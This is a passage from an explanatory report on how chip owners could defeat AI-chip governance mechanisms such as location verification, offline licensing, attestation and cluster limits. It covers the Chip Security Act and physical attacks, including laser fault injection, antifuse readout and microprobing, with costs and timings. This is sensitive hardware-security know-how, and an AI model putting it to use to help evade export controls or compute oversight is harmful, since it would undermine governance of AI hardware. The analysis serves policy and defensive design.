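# Class breaks and per-device attacks on AI chip governance mechanisms

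## AI chip governance mechanisms and the owner who attacks them

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised processors called AI accelerators, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. A governance mechanism is a function in or around such a chip that reports on or limits the chip's use, even against the owner's wishes. American interest in these mechanisms comes largely from export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved chips there through third countries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has published two widely read accounts of governance mechanisms. The practical reason for them, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), is that once a chip has left the country,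 neither the exporter nor the Commerce Department can reliably tell who holds it.

An owner who wants to use an AI chip in a forbidden way has a reason to defeat its governance mechanism. A per-device attack defeats the mechanism on one chip and must be repeated on the next. What security engineers call a class break uses a flaw or a stolen key to defeat the mechanism on every chip of a design at once. The difference matters a great deal to a state that wants tens of thousands of chips, because it would have to repeat a per-device attack on each one.

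### An attacker who owns the machine

Most commercial computer security assumes that the attacker is remote and that the server's owner cooperates with its manufacturer by installing patches, locking the door and reporting anything suspicious. In chip governance, the adversary is the owner, who has the chip in their own building for as long as they like. They can open the case, probe the circuit board, disturb the power supply and replace any units they ruin while learning. They can cut the network connection so that no remote server can send the chip a fix or a command. They can also refuse every update and keep running old software because it has a known flaw.

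Existing products rarely face anyone like this. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) points out that many of the needed functions already ship on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, but that makers do not typically build them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The nearest everyday parallels are the iPhone, which blocks unauthorised applications, and the security chip in a PC that some multiplayer games use to catch cheats. In both cases the security feature constrains the person who paid for the device. The stakes are much lower, though, and so is the budget of the person trying to get round it. (An adversary in this sense need not be a hostile state. CNAS uses the word for anyone who tries to circumvent a mechanism, such as a company evading a regulation.)

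How strong the protection must be depends on the setting, which CNAS classifies as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial. An important difference is whether the owner has to hide the tampering, either because inspectors visit or because discovery would end the supply of chips. Tamper-evidence, meaning a casing or seal on which interference leaves permanent marks, may be enough if someone can occasionally inspect the hardware. If no one can, the hardware itself has to resist the attack, which CNAS calls tamper-proofing and treats as a later stage of development. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to reach adequate hardware security.

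### The parts that the mechanisms rest on

Nearly everything below depends on public-key signatures. A signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. To sign a message *m*, the signer uses the private key to compute a signature, *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with the public key can run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which accepts only if *s* came from the matching private key and *m* is unchanged. Deriving *sk* from *pk* would take an impractical amount of computation. Whoever checks a signature therefore needs only the right public key, which need not be secret, and some assurance that nobody has replaced it.

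Chips both check signatures and produce them. Each chip holds the maker's public key and accepts firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) only if the maker signed it. The private key that makes these signatures is called the signing key. One signing key typically serves a great many chips, and it stays with the maker or the licensing authority and never enters the chip. To prove its identity to a remote verifier, a chip signs with its device key, a secret stored in that chip alone. The maker certifies the matching public key so that the verifier can tell a genuine chip from an imitation.

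The root of trust is the small part of a chip or board whose correct behaviour all the other checks depend on. It usually includes the boot ROM, the first code that runs when the power comes on. This code is fixed in the silicon at the factory, so the owner can't rewrite it, nor can the maker repair it. The boot ROM loads the first piece of firmware, verifies its signature and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then does the same for the next, up to the software that does the useful work. If any step accepts code that it should have rejected, the attacker controls everything that runs afterwards.

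Signing firmware does not stop an owner from installing an old version, because signatures do not expire. If the maker finds a hole in a version it signed two years ago, an owner who wants to exploit the hole can still install that version. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in the chip and rejecting anything older. The number must survive a loss of power and only ever increase, so designers often keep it in fuses, microscopic one-time switches that an electrical pulse permanently alters. Fuses also commonly hold the device key, or the material from which the chip derives it, and a fingerprint of the maker's public key.

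CNAS sketches how these parts might fit together on an AI chip. A hardened security module would check that the chip has valid, current firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from running. Today's AI chips have some of these components but lack others.

### Four mechanisms

**Ping-based location verification** limits how far away a chip can be by timing its reply to a signal, since no signal travels faster than light. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes the procedure for a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark server" at a known place sends a signal, the chip answers with its authenticated identity, and the server times the exchange. Light covers about 300 kilometres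 in a millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds puts the chip within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in five milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, a range that includes Kuala Lumpur and ends far short of China. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. To fake proximity, the owner has to produce the right signature from a machine near the server, so the chip must keep its device key secret. It must also sign a new random number each time, or the owner could replay an old answer. The method gives a maximum distance, not an exact position, and doesn't show what the chip is computing.

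**Offline licensing** works without a permanent connection. CNAS describes a chip that uses up its licence as it performs operations, and slows down or stops when the licence runs out. The owner then has to obtain another from the maker or a regulator. Disconnecting the chip from the network doesn't help the owner, because the licence still runs out. The chip needs to hold hardly any secrets, since the most important one, the signing key, stays with the authority. But the chip must count operations accurately and verify that each licence was signed with the authority's key, was issued for that particular chip, and has not been loaded before. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes secure meters, secure memory and monotonic counters, which can only go up, among the necessary components. The authority can also force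 owners to install security updates by attaching them to the next licence renewal. James Petrie's embedded off-switch, discussed later with the design choices, is a variant of offline licensing.

**Attestation of workloads** lets an owner prove to an outsider what a chip has been doing without handing over code or data. It normally relies on a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The chip computes a fingerprint of the firmware and software it has loaded, records some property of the job, and signs the statement with its device key. O'Gara and colleagues list the quantity of computation, the data and the training techniques as properties that the statement could cover. A verifier could use it to test a claim that a training run stayed below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the reporting threshold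 in a US executive order of 2023 that has since lapsed. As with location checks, the device key has to stay secret. Even if it does, an owner who runs altered firmware that reports the genuine version's fingerprint can get the chip to sign a false statement. Attestation also can't account for chips that never report, so a verifier needs to know how many chips the owner has.

**Limits on connecting chips into clusters** leave each chip usable but restrict how many can work together. Training a frontier model requires very fast links between many accelerators, more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s in an example from O'Gara and colleagues. They suggest encrypting the connections between components, so that a chip exchanges data at full speed only with approved partners. CNAS describes a related scheme that caps high-bandwidth communication at a set number of chips and lets the exporter adjust the cap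 as training methods change. The chips must keep their link keys secret and correctly verify each partner's identity and the signed settings that fix the cap. If the chips at both ends of a link enforce the limit, the owner gains little by unlocking one chip, because its neighbours will still restrict the connection.

If an owner unplugs the network cable, the result depends on the mechanism. A chip that needs a license stops computing once it has no valid one. A chip that is supposed to answer pings or send attestations keeps computing, and the owner faces consequences only if some authority treats the missing messages as a violation and can act on it. A cluster limit still applies, because it does not depend on the outside connection.

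### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

American law may soon require a mechanism of this kind. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsored the House bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Supporters then worked to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Chip Security Act in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The pressure grew that month with a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)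 describes the scandal alongside allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to agree to include the bill in the final defence package. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, who also said the bill had changed very little. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the package.

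The wording that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered to the House in June is a fair guide to the content, though the final version may differ. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require that data-centre AI chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" capable of showing whether someone has illegally diverted them. The definition is broad. The Senate bill that came before the US Congress in 2025 already admitted software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. Huizenga's text keeps all of these and adds examples: periodic on-site audits, periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for its chips, ping-based location verification, and anything else that the Secretary of Commerce finds convincing. (The text calls the company statements "attestations"; they are assurances from a firm, with no chip signing anything.)

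An exporter might therefore comply without adding any function to the chip. But an audit shows only where the chips were on the day of the visit. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China.

The section in Huizenga does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, or to mandate a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. On that wording, the law would not require offline licensing or cluster limits, and location verification would have to run in software or firmware on chips much like today's. When a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, the rule may require a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, but the chip keeps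 working. The bureau would have few people to read the reports. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the cost estimate from Congress's budget office, expects the committee's version of the bill to add work for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

Eastland writes that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly not feasible. That objection has been weaker since 30 November, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, the newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool was optional for operators at first. It now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and estimates their location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia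 Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*).

So tracking works at scale when the operator cooperates, but it still seems untested against an operator who does not. Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a software agent that customers install on their own servers, with functions for integrity and attestation. The operator fully controls those servers, so the agent's reports are about as trustworthy as the chip-signed evidence behind them. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* also quotes a statement in which Nvidia insists that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or back doors.

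Huizenga's bill would allow for stronger protections later. The Commerce Department would have to assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years, and it could require them up to two years after an assessment. If the bill becomes law around the turn of the year, requirements based on the first assessment could come as late as the end of 2030. Each assessment would have to estimate the cost of tampering with the chips, disabling them or otherwise getting round the protections "at-scale". That cost depends heavily on whether the attacker has to start over with each chip.

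## What separates a class break from a per-device attack

In *Class Breaks*, Schneier (2016) defines a class break as a vulnerability that "breaks not just one system, but an entire class of systems". He uses door locks as an example. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and a burglar who has opened one may still fail at the next lock of the same design. An electronic hotel lock can have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a key card for every door. If the attacker publishes the software that makes the card, people with no skill can open the doors too.

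Schneier compares per-device attacks to burglaries and class breaks to floods. Burglars break into a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood reaches every house or none. The difference matters even when the average loss is the same. Suppose an authority oversees 10,000 chips, and each chip's owner independently has a 1 per cent chance of unlocking it in a given year. The authority should expect to lose control of about 100 chips a year, and rarely fewer than 70 or more than 130. Now suppose nobody can unlock chips individually, but there is a 1 per cent chance each year that someone finds a class break. The average loss is still 100 chips a year, but the authority loses none in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 in the remaining year.

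Schneier himself points out that the comparison with floods is limited, because attackers look for class breaks, while a flood does not adapt to defences. The 1 per cent in the example would rise if a state put a few hundred engineers on the problem.

A class break is also harder to repair, because many devices fail at once. Schneier told SecureWorld (2019), a security news site, that garages can keep up with car repairs because cars break down at different times, but that nobody could fix everyone's refrigerator on the same day. Similarly, an authority that could investigate forty suspicious chips a year could not keep up if a whole product generation failed at once.

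### Break once, run everywhere

Schneier described "class break" as a term security engineers already used, and the idea is at least twenty years older than his essay. *Tamper Resistant Software*, a 1996 paper by David Aucsmith of Intel, discusses "class attacks" and gives viruses as the example. A virus can attack many computers because it can rely on certain software features being the same on all of them.

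Copy-protection engineers called this problem "break once, run everywhere", or BORE. An early use of the phrase appears in *Passive and active software objects containing bore resistant watermarking* (Venkatesan and Yacobi, 2004), a patent that two Microsoft inventors filed in May 1999. The patent concerns downloaded films, songs and programs. A hidden mark in the file, called a watermark, would make the customer's computer check for a licence before opening it. If the file had only one watermark, a pirate who found and removed it could give everyone a copy that needed no licence. Venkatesan and Yacobi introduce the phrase with "what we refer to as", so they probably did not expect readers to know it.

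By 2002 it had become a slogan. Microsoft was then planning a security system for Windows called Palladium, and the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson heard a speaker at Microsoft Research promise "BORE-resistance" that July. (According to Anderson, in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, the earlier version was "Break Once Run Anywhere", which together with "Trusted Operating Root Architecture" made an internal joke about Tora Bora. Microsoft seems to have decided that the joke was in poor taste.)

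That September a subscriber to a cryptography mailing list asked Microsoft how the promise could be true, since a song taken from one broken Palladium computer could then play anywhere. Peter Biddle, Palladium's technical director, agreed that a hardware attack could get everything out of one machine. In *Re: Cryptogram*, Biddle (2002) argued that the design still resisted BORE where a machine protected a unique secret with a unique key, because breaking that machine revealed nothing about anyone else's. He conceded that the resistance falls when machines share a secret.

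The computer scientist David Wagner replied in *Cryptogram* that this was the wrong unit of analysis, because whether an attack is BORE (break once, run everywhere) depends on the application (Wagner, 2002). In his example, a record company puts the same song on every machine, so an attacker who breaks one machine can copy the song even if the other machines' keys are safe.

Both arguments apply to AI chips, with one large difference. One copy of a song can serve everybody, but computing power can't be copied. An owner who unlocks one accelerator gains the use of only that one, unless something they learned or extracted in the process also works on others. Offline licensing and cluster limits therefore start from a better position than copy protection did. Location checks and attestation are closer to copy protection, because any machine that holds the right key can sign the message that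 the verifier receives.

### Three questions and a formula

"Class break" and "per-device attack" are convenient labels, but a single label can hide why an attack is cheap or expensive. It helps to ask three questions about any attack:

- What does the attacker learn or obtain once?
- What does the attacker have to do again for each chip?
- How many chips share the weakness?

Every attack, even one that must be repeated on each chip, depends on something the attacker first has to learn. This might be a flaw in the boot ROM, a signing key, or just where on a circuit board to attach a probe. The work repeated on each chip ranges from copying a file to weeks in a laboratory. The scope of the break is the number of chips that share the weakness: one chip, one batch, one product generation or everything the maker has sold.

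The answers about learning and repetition go straight into a cost formula:

total cost = one-time cost + number of chips × marginal cost

or, with *F* for the one-time cost, *N* for the number of chips and *m* for the marginal cost, *T* = *F* + *N* × *m*. Dividing by *N* gives the average cost per chip, *F*/*N* + *m*. As the attacker adds chips, the share of the one-time cost that falls on each one shrinks towards zero, but the marginal cost remains.

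Class breaks and per-device attacks are the two extremes of this formula. In a class break, *m* is close to zero, so the total cost is nearly the same for a hundred chips as for a hundred thousand. In a per-device attack, *N* × *m* makes up most of the total cost for a large fleet, so doubling the fleet nearly doubles the cost. An attack with a high one-time cost can still be a class break. For example, a flaw might take a large team five years to find, but using it afterwards might only require loading a file.

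Classifying attacks between the two extremes requires deciding how small a marginal cost counts as "little". It is sensible to compare that cost with the price of the chip, since an owner who has already paid for the chip will barely notice an extra 1 per cent but will certainly notice an extra 50 per cent. Time also matters, because a step that costs almost nothing in parts may still take a skilled person a day, and skilled people are harder to hire in large numbers than parts are to buy.

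Cryptography Research's 2006 conference presentation *Building Clone-Resistant Products* describes commercial counterfeiters who invest in engineering once and then look for an attack that works every time and has a low incremental cost. It recommends making cloning unprofitable as a defence. That advice only partly suits chip governance, because a state that wants the computing power for itself does not have to make a profit.

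The formula assumes that the one-time cost *F* covers all *N* chips. If the break works on only some of the attacker's chips, the attacker has to pay some or all of *F* again to break the rest, so the third question needs a separate answer.

### Five hard cases

The mechanical lock and the hotel key card are easy to classify. The table applies the three questions to five cases that are not.

| Case | Learned or obtained once | Done again for each chip | Chips that share the weakness |
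|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in every unit that needs physical work on each | The flaw and a method of using it | Opening the server, attaching equipment, trying until it works | All chips of the design |
| Key from one chip that a careless verifier accepts for all | One device key | Almost nothing | As many as the verifier lets one key represent |
| Key that one production batch shares | The batch's key | Almost nothing | One batch |
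| Laboratory attack that becomes an add-on board | The attack, then the design of the board | Buying and fitting a board | All chips that the board fits |
| Backdoor from the factory | Access to the design or the production line | Activating the backdoor | All chips made with it |

When every chip of a design shares a flaw, whether exploiting it is a class break or a per-device attack depends on how much time and skill each additional chip takes, and how often the attempt ruins the chip. A shared flaw alone can seem to meet Schneier's definition of a class break, because it affects a whole class of systems, but mechanical locks of one model also share their weaknesses, and he uses them as his example of the opposite. For example, every chip of a design might skip a signature check if someone disturbs its power supply at the right instant. If an untrained worker can do this in ten minutes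 per chip, the owner has something very close to a class break. It is a per-device attack if an engineer needs a day per chip and ruins one in five, even though the flaw affects the entire product line.

How long the effect lasts also matters. If the chip goes back to checking signatures whenever it restarts, the owner must repeat the work at each restart or leave the equipment permanently attached. A demonstration on one chip may not reveal this extra work, because the researchers only have to succeed once.

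**One key and a careless verifier.** The attacker does the difficult work in a laboratory, on a single chip, and extracts that chip's device key. If each chip has a different key, the stolen one reveals nothing about the others, and the design passes Biddle's test.

Suppose the owner of 5,000 chips has moved them from Malaysia to China, and the server that verifies their location checks only that a genuine chip signed each reply. The owner can put a key extracted from one chip in a laboratory on an ordinary computer near the server and have it answer for all 5,000. This is a class break, and its scope depends entirely on the server's rule. If the server instead expects a separate certified identity for each chip, that key covers only one chip, and the owner must repeat the laboratory work for the other 4,999. Wagner's objection to Biddle, that nobody can work out the scope of an attack from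 the chip alone, applies here.

The effect of stealing a device key also depends on the governance mechanism. A stolen key lets another machine impersonate the chip in a location check, but it doesn't unlock anything under offline licensing, because the signing key never enters the chip.

Some designs would use one key for each production batch, which falls between one key for all chips and one key for each chip. Suppose that all the chips in a batch store the same secret key, and that each accepts a licence if the licence contains a code computed with that key. Anyone who extracts the key from one chip can make licences for the rest of the batch but not for other batches, so this is a class break of limited scope.

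With 20 batches of equal size, a single extraction defeats 5 per cent of the chips. An owner with chips from *b* batches would pay roughly *b* × *F* + *N* × *m* in total. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the owner can reuse the technique and has to repeat only the extraction. When *b* is 1, this is the ordinary formula for a class break. When every chip is its own batch, *b* equals *N* and the attack is a per-device attack.

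The 5 per cent is also an average over all chips sold. A smuggler who knows which batch is broken can look for chips from that batch, so nearly all of a smuggled fleet may be vulnerable. Small batches help less than the percentage suggests, unless the maker scatters each batch across many customers.

Venkatesan and Yacobi's patent used a version of this idea. They put many watermarks into each file and gave each computer the key to only one of them. A pirate who extracted that key could remove one watermark, but computers with other keys would still detect theirs and require a licence. If pirate copies turned up, the publisher could use a fingerprint in the file to identify the customer responsible, and the authority would issue a new key to everyone else who had the old one. The keys also expired routinely, so computers had to get new ones. Offline licensing gives an authority similar leverage,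 as long as the chip's own check for an expired licence still works.

A per-device attack can become a class break without any change to the chip. The first people to carry it out may need an expert, expensive instruments and several days of adjustment for each chip. Later, someone works out which signals matter and builds a small circuit board that produces them automatically. Designing the board adds to the one-time cost, but the marginal cost falls to the price of a board and the time needed to fit it.

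Something like this happened in satellite television. Kuhn's slides, *Attacks on Pay-TV*, show several of the resulting pirate devices, including one that stopped the broadcaster from deactivating a subscriber's card.

The cost of the first demonstration is a poor guide to the cost of the thousandth repetition. A better guide is which steps have to differ from chip to chip. An add-on board can repeat an identical signal indefinitely, but it can't replace work whose result is different each time, such as reading out a secret unique to each chip. Extracting those secrets may get cheaper as technicians gain practice and tools improve, but the attacker must still physically work on every chip.

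With a factory backdoor, the attacker creates a weakness before the owner receives the chip, rather than finding one. The one-time work is to bribe an employee, break into a design company's network or influence a supplier. If the change goes into the circuit design, the backdoor is a full class break, because every chip made from that design has it and activating it may take no more than a particular input.

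Factory tampering varies in how many chips it affects. An accomplice who solders an extra component onto individual boards is carrying out a per-device attack, even though it takes place in a factory. One who alters the firmware on a single production line affects that line's output until someone notices the alteration. One who copies the list of device keys as the factory installs them can defeat every chip on the list at once, even though each chip has a unique key. None of these methods affects chips that left the factory before the tampering began.

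### Remote, patchable and public are separate matters

In Schneier's examples, a class break usually arrives over the Internet, lasts until someone issues a fix, and spreads when the attacker publishes a tool. These features are common in class breaks in ordinary computing, but none is part of the definition, and a class break on AI chips can lack some of them.

Physical attacks can lead to class breaks, as remote attacks can. Remote access makes a class break more dangerous for burglary victims, but a chip's owner already has the chip and doesn't need to attack it remotely. An attacker might cut open one chip, read the boot ROM under a microscope and find that it accepts a certain kind of malformed firmware. From then on, the attacker needs only a firmware file, which works on every chip with that boot ROM. The microscope work is done only once, so destroying a dozen chips would be a trivial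 loss to an attacker who could then unlock thousands.

A software attack can also be limited to one unit. Aucsmith's 1996 design was intended to limit attacks in this way. The installer built the protective code differently on each computer, with its own sequence of instructions and its own cryptographic keys. An attacker who analysed the copy on one machine could not predict the copy on the next, so a program written to defeat one would probably fail on others. The equivalent for an AI chip might be a diagnostic mode that opens with a different password on each unit, so that someone who discovers one password through software alone can unlock only that chip.

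Giving devices different passwords protects them only if attackers can't predict the passwords. If the factory derives each one from the serial number by a simple rule, anyone who works out the rule can find every device's password, which is a class break. Aucsmith also thought it was impossible to entirely prevent attacks by an owner with full control of a PC, and that the realistic aim was to make them a poor investment for the attacker.

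A break's scope is the number of chips it defeats, and its patchability affects how long it keeps working. A flaw in ordinary firmware and a flaw in the boot ROM can have the same scope when discovered, but the maker can patch only the firmware. Per-device attacks can be permanent too. If a chip's silicon malfunctions when its power supply is disturbed, new firmware may make the attack harder without removing the cause.

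Pay-television companies dealt with class breaks by keeping the secrets in a removable smart card. The patent *Method and apparatus for preventing piracy of digital content* explains that an operator could then restore security after a break without replacing the whole receiver, but that regular breaks led to repeated, costly replacements. If an accelerator's root of trust is on the same chip as its processor, it can't be replaced separately. The owner can also refuse software updates, so a patch narrows the scope of a break only if the authority can make the chip, or the server that checks it, reject the old version.

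Publishing an attack can spare later attackers nearly all of the one-time research cost, *F*. For a class break, *F* is most of the total cost, which is why Schneier worries about unskilled people using other people's tools. Publishing a per-device attack has a smaller effect, because attackers must still pay *m* for each of *N* devices. For a large fleet, the total cost may hardly change.

A state that wants to use its own chips has good reason to keep a class break secret. Only its engineers need to know about the flaw, and disclosure would let the maker fix the next production run and the authority tighten its checks. The absence of published class breaks against a governance mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none exists, particularly if the mechanism is new and few independent researchers have had a reason to attack it.

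## Physical attacks that must be repeated on every chip

Thirty years of attacks on pay-television cards, bank cards and cheap microcontrollers have produced a large literature on defeating a chip's defences by hand. Very little of it concerns AI accelerators, and how much applies to them depends mostly on what the attacker wants. An attacker who wants a secret, such as a device key, can succeed even if the chip is destroyed, but one who wants the chip's computing power has to put it back in a server afterwards and run it at high temperatures for years.

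Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* (2020) classifies attacks by how far they go into the chip. Noninvasive attacks leave it untouched. Semi-invasive attacks remove the packaging but leave the thin glass layer over the circuit intact, and invasive attacks go through that layer too. Deeper attacks usually take more equipment and are more likely to destroy the chip.

### Attacks from outside the chip

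Some security functions sit in a separate chip on the circuit board, where an owner can replace or bypass them without opening the processor. Jonathan H of TamperSec, which develops protective enclosures for AI hardware, gives the example of the CEC1736, a chip on the H100's board that authenticates the memory holding the GPU's firmware. He thinks swapping it for a counterfeit would be simpler than any attack on the GPU itself. The swap would achieve little, though, if the GPU's own boot ROM also checked the firmware and rejected an altered version.

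Pay-television pirates exploited this kind of separation. Anderson describes a subscriber card in which one chip always computed the key for the current programme and passed it to a second chip, which checked whether the subscriber was entitled to it. The pirates tapped the wire between the two chips. An accelerator that relied on a plain "licence valid" signal from a neighbouring chip would have the same weakness.

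The work on each board is ordinary electronics repair, done with soldering equipment, and it puts the expensive silicon at little risk. Once someone has designed the replacement part, only the fitting remains, so this is the physical attack closest to a class break. (Equipment on the memory bus can also expose attestation keys, whose value depends on how many chips one key can represent.)

Side-channel measurement can be done without altering even the board. A chip's power consumption and radio emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing, and an attacker who records them while the chip uses a secret key may be able to calculate the key. When Paul Kocher announced an efficient way of doing this in 1998, every smartcard on the market proved highly vulnerable, and the industry lost about two years developing countermeasures. Anderson suspects that makers of larger chips left out some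 of the best countermeasures to avoid paying patent royalties.

The attacker needs measuring equipment and skill in signal processing. Knowing when the chip uses its key and how to process the measurements helps with every later chip, but if each chip has its own key, the attacker must take new measurements for each one. The time per chip depends on how strongly the design leaks information about the key, so a figure for one product is a poor guide to another.

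This method can only extract secrets. A licence check that uses only a public key has no secret to extract, as Petrie (2025) notes of his own design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. To bypass the check, the chip's owner has to make the check itself malfunction.

### Making a working chip err

Fault injection disturbs a chip at a chosen moment, typically while it is checking a signature or a permission, so that it accepts something it should reject. The disturbance can be a dip in the supply voltage, an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of laser light on the silicon. Basic equipment is cheap. Anderson and Sergei Skorobogatov reported in 2002 that a photographic flashgun mounted on a microscope could cause faults useful to an attacker. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says home-built laser systems now cost less than €1,000.

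The best recent evidence comes from the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller that Raspberry Pi released with an open invitation to break its security. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes voltage, electromagnetic and laser attacks that succeeded despite the chip's dedicated countermeasures. Raspberry Pi then hardened the boot code in a revised version, the A4.

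Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, got past the revised version's defences too. Plin attacked the debug port, an engineering connection that gives control of the processor and that the owner of a finished product can permanently disable. On the chip tested, the port was disabled and the glitch detector was on its most sensitive setting. Transistors emit a little infrared light when they switch, so Plin narrowed down where to aim a laser by photographing the running chip in five sessions of about 11 hours each and comparing the images. The main laser scan then had to cover only 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area, and it found two sensitive spots less than two micrometres apart. After calibration, a sequence of laser pulses reopened the port in as little as five seconds, and Plin used it to recover a secret stored on the chip.

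The equipment cost about $250,000. The 55 hours of photography are needed only once if the spots are in the same place on every A4, which they should be, since all A4s have the same layout. But Plin tested a single chip, and small differences in mounting or thickness might force an attacker to recalibrate for each one. The attacker must also cut away packaging to expose the back of the silicon, which the five seconds don't include. Access lasts only until the processor fully resets, so the attacker needs the laser again after every full reset.

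An accelerator would be a much less convenient target. The back of its silicon faces the heat sink, so a laser could reach it only with the normal cooling removed. The circuits are also much finer. According to *Tamper Resistance*, researchers have caused single faults with lasers on chips with features as small as 28 nanometres, although the laser spot is about a micrometre wide. On the H100, a square micrometre holds roughly a hundred transistors. Plin notes that too much laser energy can also make a chip lock up. An add-on board can produce voltage faults, which avoid the optical problems, but it would have to work reliably on a processor that draws hundreds of watts.

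### Reading the fuses of the RP2350

Fuses often hold the device key, so reading them gives an attacker the chip's identity. The RP2350 uses antifuses, in which the programming pulse creates an electrical connection instead of breaking one. Suppliers had long advertised antifuses as almost impossible to read, because the only physical change is a rupture in an insulating layer about a nanometre thick. One way to see the rupture is to cut out each cell and put it under a transmission electron microscope. A commercial laboratory quoted just over $3,000 per specimen, so reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

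Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues at the security company IOActive found a far cheaper way to extract data from antifuses, described in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025). They chose the RP2350 chip because anyone could buy it and write to its antifuses. They wrote known patterns to test chips so that they could match what they saw to the data and work out where the chip stores each bit.

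To read a chip, researchers dissolved its package in acid and polished the silicon down to the lowest layer of wiring. They then imaged it with a focused ion beam (FIB), a fine stream of charged atoms that leaves a positive charge on each contact it touches. The charge drains away at programmed cells, so their contacts look bright in the image, while contacts at blank cells keep the charge and look dark. The contrast was strong enough for image-processing software to read the bits.

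The paper and the team's longer account, *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), give these figures:

| Work | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|
| Developing the method on test chips (once) | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Mapping the memory (once, part of the above) | 2 test chips, about 3 days |
| Preparing a target chip | about 1 day |
| Reading a key from it | a few hours of FIB time |
| Reading one of the memory's 24 sections, 4,096 bits | about 1 hour, after preparation |
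| Reading the whole memory | perhaps 1 more day |
| Renting a FIB at the University of Washington | $200 an hour, plus $165 for staff |
| Buying a FIB | several hundred thousand dollars |

Renting a machine and its operator for four hours would cost $1,460, plus the day of preparation. The team warned of a small chance of damaging a chip before reading it, and expected a real attacker to obtain several chips.

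Two neighbouring cells share each contact, so a bright spot in the images shows only that at least one of them is programmed. If the cells next to a key are blank, the images reveal the whole key, and the team thought this would be common in practice. As a stopgap for this memory design, they suggested storing the opposite of each bit in the neighbouring cell, which makes every contact look bright and needs no change to the silicon. They were already working on ways to read the two cells separately and expected the defence to fail eventually.

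Reading the fuses destroys the chip. If a location check expects a signature from each registered chip, the owner could read a chip's key and sign for it from anywhere, but would no longer have the chip. The attack is useful only if the key has a use beyond its own chip, for instance because a whole batch shares it. Zonenberg and colleagues say that the attack doesn't allow mass compromise of RP2350s already in use.

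The H100 also differs greatly from the RP2350 in manufacturing process and area. The RP2350 has 40-nanometre circuits on 5.5 square millimetres of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the H100 with 4N, a version of its 5-nanometre process, and the chip covers about 814 square millimetres. The difference in area matters less than it might seem, because someone reading the fuses doesn't need to preserve the rest of the chip. The RP2350's entire fuse memory occupied less than a tenth of a square millimetre.

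The finer circuits are a bigger obstacle. Contacts are smaller and closer together, and the transistors stand up from the surface as fins, which makes the layers harder to strip cleanly. The IOActive team believes the same physics applies to antifuses from many manufacturers and generations, but calls for more research into which memories the method can read. A designer can make the readout less useful by encrypting the fuses' contents and hiding the decryption circuit among millions of other gates. Each chip ruined during practice would also cost tens of thousands of dollars, compared with about a dollar for an RP2350.

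### Probing and rewiring the circuit

In microprobing, the attacker opens the chip and places fine needles on its internal wires while it runs. The usual target is the bus that carries data to and from the processor. On an unprotected smartcard, recording a single bus wire can be enough to reconstruct a key. Anderson writes that laboratories can buy the probing stations second-hand and that a few drops of nitric acid will usually remove the packaging.

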